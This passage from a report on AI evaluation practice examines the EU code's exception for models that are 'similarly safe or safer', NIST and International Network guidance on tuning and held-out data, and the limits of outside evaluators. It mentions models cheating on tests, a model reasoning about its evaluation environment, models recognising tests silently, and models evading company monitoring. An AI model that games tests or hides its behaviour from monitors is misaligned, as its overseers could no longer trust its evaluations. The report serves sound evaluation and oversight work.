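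The code normally requires independent outside evaluations, but it makes an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. A new model could seem to qualify because the developer put less effort into eliciting its capabilities. Suppose both models have a true score of 50%. If the developer reports the best of ten equally good settings on 200 tasks for the old model but tries only one setting for the new one, the new model's reported score will be 5.4 points lower on average. The code requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, but it doesn't specify a size or require equal effort on both models.

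In January 2026, the US agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU.

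The network is more explicit than the EU code about tuning. It warns that elicitation can either miss abilities or overfit, and calls tuning on the data used for the final result "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". It recommends dividing the cases into three separate sets:

- two to five cases for exploring how the model behaves
- 70% to 80% of the cases for tuning prompts and settings
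- 20% to 30% for the final score, which evaluators shouldn't look at during tuning

Evaluators should also record every setting they tried and explain why they discarded some. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of cases usually matters more. The final set can easily be too small to support a claim of low ability. If it is a quarter of a 200-case benchmark, it has 50 cases, and a model that fails all 50 could still have a true success rate as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level.

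The network's guidance mainly covers tests of ability. It excludes attacks on safeguards, trials with human users, and tests of a model's tendency to misbehave. A developer could follow all of it and still have little evidence that a model behaves well or that its safeguards work.

### Questions to put to the claim

1. Which version did the evaluators test, and is it the version that people will use? For a claim about ability, did they also test one without safeguards?
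2. How many prompts, tools and attempts did they try, and could a determined attacker try more?
3. Is the reported score the highest, the lowest or an average, and did the evaluators choose that measure before seeing the results?
4. How many versions of the model failed the same test before this one passed?
5. How did the evaluators count cheating, refusals and broken runs, and what would the score be under another reasonable rule?
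6. How large a danger could the test have missed? For a claim of low danger, the upper end of the interval matters more than the central estimate.
7. Who could have prevented publication of an unfavorable result?

If nobody knows how hard the evaluators searched, a low score is weak evidence that an attacker would also fail, though this gap doesn't mean that the model is dangerous.

### What an outside evaluator can settle

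An outside evaluator can check whether a good result holds up on tests that the developer hasn't seen and so couldn't use for tuning. In the example with 90 misbehaving versions, nine passed the first test along with the ten good ones. If a second test catches 90% of those nine, only about one will pass both, and the share of misbehaving versions among those that pass falls from 47% to about 8%. This works only if the two tests miss different kinds of misbehavior. A copy of the first test with new cases would correct for luck but could miss the same kinds.

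NIST has started a program, AITE, that tests models on data developers haven't seen. It will begin with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping the test data secret doesn't prevent adaptive overfitting if developers see their scores and then submit revised models. NIST suggests that evaluators publish transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, so others can look for cheating while the remaining tasks stay hidden.

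Unseen tests can't establish the most a model could do with better elicitation, or how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and the International Network warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading a company's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

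An outside evaluator may not be free to report everything either. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
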